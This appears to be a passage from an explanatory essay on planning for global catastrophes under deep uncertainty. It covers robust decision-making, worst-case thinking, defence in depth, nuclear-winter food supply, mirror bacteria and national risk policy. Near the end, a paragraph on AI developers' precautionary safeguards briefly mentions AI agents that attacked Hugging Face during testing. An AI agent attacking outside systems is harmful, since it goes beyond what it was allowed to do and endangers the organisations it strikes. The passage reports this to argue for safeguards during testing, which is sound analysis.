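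In that case it may be worth paying to keep both choices open. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this to buying an option in finance, where people pay now for the right to act later. A government could fund research and small experiments so that it could use geoengineering in an emergency. Waiting is risky, though, because some damage from warming is irreversible. Having the technology ready might also tempt a government to use it too soon.

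### Looking for robust options

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making in the early 2000s as a method for choosing under deep uncertainty. Analysts test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, based on different models and assumptions. They identify the conditions in which it fails, change it to reduce those failures, and test it again. They want an option that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

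RAND researchers used this method to test the long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the plan would do badly mainly if rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies fell more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions and consider investing in water efficiency earlier, without first agreeing on a forecast of the local climate.

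The table applies a simplified version to pandemics. The figures are invented and show the total cost of preparation and damage in billions of pounds.

| Option | No pandemic | Influenza | New coronavirus | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Influenza drugs and vaccines | 5 | 60 | 290 | 990 |
| General defences, such as masks and rapid tests | 10 | 100 | 110 | 500 |
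| Permanently closed borders | 400 | 400 | 400 | 450 |

A planner using maximin would close the borders for good, because that would cost at most £450 billion, compared with £500 billion for general defences. But the country would then pay £400 billion even if no pandemic came. General defences never cost over £50 billion more than the cheapest option in any future, while every other option costs at least £400 billion more than the cheapest in at least one future. An analyst looking for a robust option would therefore choose general defences. This choice would also avoid Britain's mistake before Covid-19 of preparing mainly for influenza.

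This result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the table had a column for a disease that would kill everyone unless the borders were already closed, general defences would no longer look robust. The analyst would have to judge whether that disease was probable enough to include. Robust decision-making can still help, because officials only have to make this judgement for the few futures in which their preferred option fails.

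### Clarke, Schneier and what might happen

The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks people worry too little about worst cases. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he objects to the common view that it's irrational to worry about unlikely events such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. He wants people to pay more attention to consequences. In a University of Chicago Press interview about the book, he says this "possibilistic thinking" can balance thinking about probabilities. His 2008 paper *Possibilistic thinking* adds that there is no meaningful distribution of past large disasters from which to calculate the odds.

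The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the same phrase as a criticism. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), he argues that when people can't work out what is likely to go wrong, they speculate about what could go wrong and act as if it will. This leaves out half of the cost-benefit calculation, since precautions also have costs and risks. It also turns ignorance into a reason for action, and can lead to dangerous escalation if a country acts as though an enemy is about to attack.

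*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the example of the "1% doctrine" associated with Dick Cheney, the US vice president from 2001 to 2009. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat that as a certainty in its response. Suppose that such a weapon would kill 100,000 people. A 1% chance means 1,000 expected deaths, but under the doctrine the government would respond as if all 100,000 people would die. A military response that killed 5,000 people would then seem justified, although it would kill five times as many as it could be expected to save.

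Clarke is not committed to anything like this, because he says possibilistic thinking does not ignore likelihood. Schneier also accepts that attacks that are both extremely unlikely and extremely damaging require a new approach, and he recommends agility and resilience in his talk *Security in an Age of Catastrophic Risk*. They differ mainly about whether people can imagine a disaster vividly without starting to believe it is likely.

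Fukushima supports Clarke's argument, because TEPCO's managers did not act on their own staff's worst-case calculation. But the American and British governments invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons that turned out not to exist, which supports Schneier's argument. The best safeguard against the danger Schneier describes is to examine the worst case for the response as carefully as the worst case for the threat. Even then, people may find it easier to imagine what an enemy could do than what could go wrong with their own plan.

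### When the response does the damage

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar criticism of existential-risk research from inside the field. When they wrote their 2021 paper, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of "response risk", the risk that researchers will recommend measures that do humanity more harm than good. They think this is especially likely if a small group treats its own values as everyone's.

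Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Under the 2013 version, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made major technological progress, that would be a catastrophe, which many people would find odd. Someone who accepts the definition might support taking serious risks to keep technology advancing, while someone who cares only about avoiding extinction might prefer to slow it down. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study how humanity could die out separately from what kind of future would be best. They also want a wider range of people to judge the resulting policies.

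A defender of the field could reply that expected value already accounts for harmful responses, so a measure that would cause more danger than it prevents would rank below doing nothing. Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention also avoids most of the disputed values, because it relies on the lives of people alive today and on what voters would accept. A government that does nothing is making a choice about values too.

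This reply is right in principle, but it depends on someone estimating the harm honestly. People who have spent years studying a danger may underestimate the harm their preferred solution would do, just as the laboratories that built particle colliders had an interest in finding them safe. Public deliberation could help by including people who would bear the costs. It would help less with technical questions, such as how far a virus would spread, and today's voters might still give too little weight to foreigners or future generations.

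### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the usual example of a response that could be worse than the danger. It compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from materials as common as glass, metal and a battery, in which case at least a few people among billions would have used one.

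Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually find something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly improve policing and international cooperation. In his most extreme example of what full protection might require, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly records sound and video, computers look for suspicious activity, and officials intervene when they find it. A single country that refused to take part could put everyone at risk.

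A global surveillance system could itself cause an existential catastrophe if a dictator took it over and made his rule permanent. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size. If surveillance cut the chance of such a disaster from 10% to 1%, and one in 20 of these disasters would have been existential, it would remove 0.45 percentage points of existential risk. If it also created a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship, it would increase existential risk overall.

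Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he presents it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global government that other reasons could outweigh. He also warns that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. Many dangers can be reduced by less drastic means. Fast vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would reduce the threat from engineered diseases without anyone watching every laboratory and home. The argument for surveillance is strongest for a weapon that anybody could make and no defence could stop, but such a weapon may not exist.

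### The doomsday conference in Vienna

Warnings are also a response, and they can do harm too. On 12 and 13 November 2026, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna held a "Doomsday Conference" to mark a date on which the world was supposed to end. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of population growth. On this curve, the population roughly doubles each time the time left before late 2026 halves, so it becomes infinite at that point. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) reports that the margin of error was about five and a half years, and that von Foerster picked Friday 13 November because it was his birthday.

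He meant it as a warning about unchecked growth. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the curve fitted the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. Then birth rates fell, and the world now has about 8.3 billion people. The economist Javier Birchenall says the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law.

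The Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that the conference discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make matters worse. Participants cited acid rain and the ozone layer as successes, because dire warnings spurred countries to cut pollution. Mathematical models of Covid-19 also led governments to impose lockdowns, which helped keep the worst predictions from coming true. A warning that helps prevent a catastrophe can later look like a false alarm.

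Warning about a dangerous technology can also encourage people to build it. Some people fear that this is happening with AI, because companies that describe their models as extremely dangerous also make them sound extremely powerful, which encourages investors and governments to build more. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable at the time, but it helped start the American effort to build a bomb, and Germany never came close to building one.

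Fear of a disaster can also lead people to do great harm in trying to prevent it. Von Foerster suggested controlling population with measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In the 1970s, concern about overpopulation contributed to a campaign in India that sterilised more than six million people in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force. There is no reason to blame von Foerster's paper for the campaign.

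According to the Hindustan Times, warnings are more likely to prompt useful action if they describe credible consequences and a way to prevent them. The warnings about ozone did both. Chemists had identified the gases responsible in 1974, and companies could develop substitutes. But governments didn't agree to a global treaty until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. People warning of a catastrophe with no early stages would have no evidence like the ozone hole to show.

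## Planning for a catastrophe that has never happened

People who take an unprecedented danger seriously have to decide what to do about it without a past plan to copy. One approach is to identify what would have to fail before everyone died, then make each of those failures less likely.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, for example by keeping a dangerous virus inside the laboratory. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, as quarantines and vaccines might. Resilience allows some people to survive even a global catastrophe and eventually recover.

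Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose an engineered disease has a 20% chance of causing a serious outbreak this century, the outbreak would have a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that catastrophe would have a 1% chance of ending in extinction. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% chance of extinction, or 1 in 5,000.

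Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so cutting e from 1% to 0.5% helps as much as cutting c from 20% to 10%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should look for the number that is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100%, because nobody could do much between the impact and the spread of dust around the world, so they would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies. For most other dangers, the cheap improvements to any one layer eventually run out, so a planner with a large budget should spend on all three.

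This advice is based only on the risk of extinction. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2%. Halving c or g would reduce it to 1%, but halving e would leave it unchanged, and billions of people might still die. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore prefer prevention and response, even where resilience would reduce the risk of extinction just as much for the same money.

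### When the layers fail together

The formula uses the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. A planner who estimates each layer's chance of failure separately can get an answer that is far too low. For example, governments might cooperate well in nine out of ten possible futures and hardly at all in the tenth.

| | Good cooperation (90% of futures) | Poor cooperation (10% of futures) | Average |
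|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe starts | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| It would become global | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| It would then end in extinction | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| All three happen | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 500 |

The first three averages are the figures from the earlier example, and multiplying them again gives 1 in 5,000. The true risk is ten times higher, and 98% of it comes from the futures with poor cooperation. A catastrophe is a sign that cooperation may have broken down, so once one has started, the chance that it becomes global is about 21% rather than 10%, and the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction is 4.7% rather than 1%. Multiplying 20% by these two higher figures gives the true risk. Multiplying the averages treats the three stages as independent, which is the same kind of error as treating a reactor's two backup generators as independent.

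Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a shared weakness of this kind a risk factor. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced airlines to divert flights there, and the parked planes blocked the taxiway, so aircraft had to taxi on the runway. In the table, halving the chance of poor cooperation would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 980. However, nobody knows how to bring about better international cooperation, whereas a government can buy masks.

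A first catastrophe can also weaken defences against a second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could make food prices soar and power and water systems collapse, overwhelming governments when people most needed them. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some past mass extinctions probably resulted from several stresses at once. The asteroid that killed most dinosaurs, for example, struck a world already stressed by enormous volcanic eruptions in India.

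Measures can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research needed for a treatment. They left such interactions out of their model, so it is more useful for working out what planners should ask than for estimating the actual probability.

### Starting from what could fail

A list of hazards can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Some researchers therefore begin with what people need to survive and ask what could take it away.

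*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) divides each catastrophe into three parts. The first is a critical system, such as the food supply, that stops working. The second is a way for the failure to spread around the world, such as air currents, air travel or computer networks. The third is a failure to prevent or limit the damage, which may come from a technical gap, a careless individual or a badly designed institution. The paper's examples include Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, because the authorities that supervised it were also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

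Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios in this way and found that an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all cause famine by blocking sunlight. A planner who considered each separately might decide that it was too unlikely to justify research into growing food without sunlight. If each had a 1% chance of happening, research that worked for all three would be worth about three times as much as it would seem to a planner who considered only one. Avin and colleagues add that a measure that helps against several hazards isn't automatically a priority, since its cost and effectiveness matter too.

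Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. A solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph lines but did little other harm, because hardly anyone depended on electricity. An equally strong storm today might cut off power to millions of people, because society has become more vulnerable to the same hazard. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow or indirect routes to extinction, which Liu, Lauta and Maas think researchers neglect in favour of sudden explosions.

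*Governing Boring Apocalypses* also warns that reducing direct hazards could indirectly make humanity more vulnerable. For example, a government might move all its research on dangerous viruses into one very secure laboratory. This would make an accidental release less likely, but if something went wrong there, the country would have no other experts to call on.

British planners already prepare for consequences that several emergencies share, but they test those preparations only against reasonable worst-case scenarios. A planner who starts from a critical system can ask what would happen if it failed completely, without having to estimate how likely that is.

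The approach works less well against an intelligent opponent than against a natural hazard such as a volcano, because a group trying to kill everyone could look for shelters and food stores. It can also lead to recommendations so broad that they apply to every problem. *What could go wrong?*, which summarises a 2023 report on hazards that could escalate, lists loss of trust and cooperation among the dangers. Few people would disagree, but that is too general for an official to budget for.

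### Years of failed harvests

A more specific plan might, for example, address a loss of sunlight. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could rise too high for rain to wash it out. It could then absorb sunlight for years, leaving the ground colder and drier. A large volcanic eruption would instead release sulphur dioxide, which would turn into tiny acid droplets that reflect sunlight back into space. Most of these droplets would fall out of the atmosphere within a few years.

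Xia and colleagues, who produced the estimate of five billion famine deaths, modelled wars of several sizes.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Type of war | Fall in calories from the world's crops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | Smallest war between India and Pakistan | 7% over the first five years |
| 47 million tonnes | Largest war between India and Pakistan | Up to 50% |
| 150 million tonnes | War between the United States and Russia | About 90% after three or four years |

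Večernji list's *Ovo su jedine zemlje koje bi mogle preživjeti nuklearnu katastrofu* reports even greater losses in some countries, up to 97% in major powers including the United States, Russia and China. All these results depend on how much soot would rise high enough, which Reisner and colleagues dispute. Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food and would change little about how they produce it, so five billion deaths is an estimate of what could happen without an effective response.

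A milder loss of sunlight has happened before. After Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815, cold weather ruined harvests in parts of Europe and North America. In 2022, the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani used evidence from ice cores to estimate a roughly 1-in-6 chance of an eruption on this scale this century. A 90% fall in the world's crops would be unprecedented, but governments that doubt it could happen still have a reason to prepare.

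Researchers have proposed several foods that need little or no sunlight. Farmers could move potatoes and wheat to places that are now too warm for them, and coastal communities could grow seaweed. Paper mills could switch to making sugar from wood, and factories could feed natural gas to microbes that produce protein. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) examined whether people could live on such foods after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. The combinations it considered met most nutritional needs but might provide too little vitamin D, E and K. The study assumed an effective response, but acknowledged that nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would survive.

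New Zealand is a useful test case because it produces far more food than its people eat. Večernji list reports that its dairy exports alone could provide more than three times the energy its population needs, and that a severe nuclear winter might cut food production by 61%. Even if dairy production fell that much, it could still provide about 1.2 times the energy the population needs.

That calculation leaves out how farmers would produce the milk and get it to people. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) found that wheat and carrots were the combination of crops that could feed New Zealand from the least land if all trade stopped. But the frost-resistant crops New Zealand grows now would fall 26% short of the population's needs after a war with no nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe nuclear winter. Farmers would have to plant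 far more of these crops or rely on milk and meat. Either way, they would need machinery that runs on imported diesel. Nick Wilson, one of the researchers, warned of a "false sense of security", according to Večernji list.

A useful plan would include seed, fuel and spare parts as well as food. Preparation also has to start before the catastrophe, because a factory that has never made food from wood is unlikely to do so at full scale in the first months of a famine.

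### Which countries could cope

Boyd and Wilson's study compared 38 island nations under 5, 27 and 150 million tonnes of soot. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) reports that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were best able to feed themselves. In the worst scenario, Australia could still produce 16,069 kilocalories per person per day, compared with the 2,200 a person needs, according to Business Today's *Which countries could survive an apocalypse?*. But Australia imports much of its fuel and fertiliser, and its military alliances with the United States and Britain make it a more likely target than New Zealand.

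In *No Place to Hide?* (August 2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on a wider range of catastrophes: the loss of sunlight, the collapse of infrastructure such as electricity grids, and severe pandemics. They noted every factor that a document linked to resilience, then counted how often each country came up, either by name or because it had those factors.

Australia came up most often. In *no place to hide*, a summary of the paper, Jehn says that only Australia, New Zealand and Japan have evidence of resilience in all three categories. Deutschlandfunk's *Welches Land ist am besten auf den Weltuntergang vorbereitet?* (2026) adds Iceland, Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Switzerland to the countries that did well. Jehn and colleagues found no country resilient to everything.

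Protection against one catastrophe can increase vulnerability to another. An isolated island can close its borders during a pandemic, but would be far from help if its power grid failed. An industrialised country has more factories to convert to food production, but also depends more on computers and complicated supply chains. Small farms that use little fertiliser would be less affected by a collapse of trade, though they produce less food even in normal times.

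Covid-19 provides some evidence that isolation helps in a pandemic. According to Jehn, excess deaths were 64.8 per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, although the islands generally had worse scores on an international index of preparedness. This also shows that experts can be wrong about which countries are well prepared, even for a familiar type of disaster.

The count is weak evidence about which country would do best. A factor qualified if it was mentioned even once, whether the mention came from data, a model or theory. Researchers have also studied Australia and New Zealand unusually closely, and Boyd co-authored both the island study and the review. Jehn and colleagues say their results are illustrative and not a definitive ranking.

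Their policy advice is more useful than the ranking. A country can't move to the southern hemisphere, but it can reduce inequality, store seeds and plan for a loss of trade. In Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn calls for three steps:

- Governments should include nuclear war, huge eruptions and continent-wide blackouts in national risk assessments.
- They should agree on emergency trade rules beforehand.
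- They should pay for pilot projects to show which foods factories and farms could produce without much sunlight or fertiliser.

Trade rules matter because a food export ban may look sensible to each country that imposes one, yet cause famine in countries that could otherwise have bought enough food.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A danger that doesn't exist yet, such as mirror bacteria, calls for a different plan. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has found or made, would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

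In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the article's first author, had herself been working towards a mirror cell. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria.
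2. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria also depend on these shapes, so they might not keep the population down.
3. Mirror bacteria could find enough food to spread through soil, water, plants and animals.

Evidence supports each step. Enzymes break down mirror proteins very slowly, and immune cells usually have to cut up a protein before they can organise a strong attack on it. In experiments, animals have produced few antibodies against mirror proteins. To infect bacteria, a virus must attach to their surface and use their machinery to copy itself, and neither should work with a mirror cell. Some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients such as glycerol, which are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions of these bacteria should be able to do so too.

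Nobody has tested all three steps together, because that would require a mirror bacterium. Such bacteria might grow too slowly in the body to cause serious illness, and some immune defences attach to many kinds of surface and might still work. Each experiment on a mirror molecule provides evidence about one part of the argument, but a living cell could behave differently. The group therefore recommended studying the risks further without making a mirror organism.

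A mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away when the group published its warning. In 2022, Ting Zhu's laboratory in China reported making a mirror version of a large enzyme that produces RNA. That was difficult, but a living cell needs hundreds of different proteins working together.

Some scientists thought the warning was premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to prohibiting the transistor because it would lead to cybercrime decades later. Zhu argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remained a distant prospect and that fear of them should not stop research on mirror molecules, which could be used as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

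The warning already allowed for most of this work, since chemists can make mirror molecules without making a living cell. Ellington's comparison would be stronger if people had to give up mirror drugs to avoid mirror bacteria. Deciding where to stop is harder, because a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make drug research much easier but would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell.

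The three layers help explain why the group concentrated on prevention. At present, prevention requires a small number of laboratories to give up one goal. Response would be much harder, because many antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria, and even a drug that cured people could not protect the world's forests and crops. Resilience might also fail if the bacteria stayed in the soil and water that survivors depended on. People who find the warning even somewhat plausible can support stopping now without agreeing on a probability, because stopping would mean giving up little.

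Scientists and official advisers responded quickly. In February 2025, many participants at a biotechnology meeting in Asilomar, California, supported a call not to create mirror life. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year discussed which research should continue, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. These recommendations are not binding, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

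A voluntary agreement also can't stop someone who wants to cause harm, and publicity might attract such people. But for now they would need skills that few scientists have and years of work, so funders and laboratories have time to set rules before the work becomes easier.

### What the United States asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires American officials to assess these risks, looking 30 years ahead. It also requires them to write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, including food, water, shelter, sanitation and communication, and then to test it in an exercise.

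The strategy therefore starts from what people need, much as Avin and colleagues suggest, and could be useful after a disaster nobody predicted. It concentrates on response and resilience. The Act also calls for officials to work with allied countries and to encourage households not to depend entirely on government relief.

Officials commissioned the assessment from RAND, which published it in October 2024. It covered six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and artificial intelligence. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, mainly because of the hazards that people influence.

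As with Ord's estimates, the evidence was much stronger for asteroids and supervolcanoes than for nuclear war and AI. RAND treated AI partly as something that could worsen other dangers, for example by helping people design a pathogen or by speeding up decisions in a nuclear crisis. This avoids having to imagine one particular AI disaster, but makes it harder to say how much of the total risk comes from AI.

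RAND recommended doing more research to reduce these uncertainties and making plans for hazards where the evidence was good enough. This is reasonable if research can produce the evidence in time. But if officials wait for equally good evidence about every hazard, they will plan for asteroids long before engineered diseases, even if the diseases are much more likely to kill everyone.

American policy then changed direction in March 2025, when President Trump ordered that state and local governments take a larger role in preparing for disasters and called for a national register of risks to infrastructure. A state may know better than Washington how to prepare for its own floods and storms. But it can't negotiate food trade with other countries or decide how the nation should share its fuel during a nuclear winter, so a strategy for global catastrophe would still need the federal government.

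### Safeguards before proof

Some AI developers promise to add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This rule doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Price recommends. But OpenAI both sells the model and decides which precautions are sufficient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were never on sale, so the rule also has to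 apply during testing.

### Two plans for a volcano

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines shows what ordinary disaster planning can achieve. The volcano had been quiet for about 500 years, but geologists mapped the deposits from earlier eruptions, measured earthquakes and gas, and warned officials when the danger increased. Tens of thousands of people left before the main eruption on 15 June. The US Geological Survey estimates that the warnings saved at least 5,000 lives.

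The eruption also cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two, but harvests continued. A plan for a much larger eruption would have to protect people thousands of kilometres from any volcano. Officials could test parts of it, for example by asking a paper mill to produce edible sugar or by running a farming region for a week on rationed diesel, but they couldn't rehearse several years of worldwide food shortages.

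| | Eruption like Pinatubo | Global loss of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Old deposits, local earthquakes and gas measurements | Past eruptions such as Tambora, climate and crop models, and disputed estimates of soot |
| Target | Get people out of the danger zone within days or weeks | Feed the whole population for several years, even if trade collapses |
| Measures | Hazard maps, alert levels, evacuation routes and shelters | Frost-resistant seed, fuel reserves, factories that can switch to food, rationing and trade agreements |
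| Test of success | Most people leave before the eruption, and officials can improve the plan afterwards | Pilot projects and exercises produce enough food quickly enough, but only a real catastrophe can test the whole plan |
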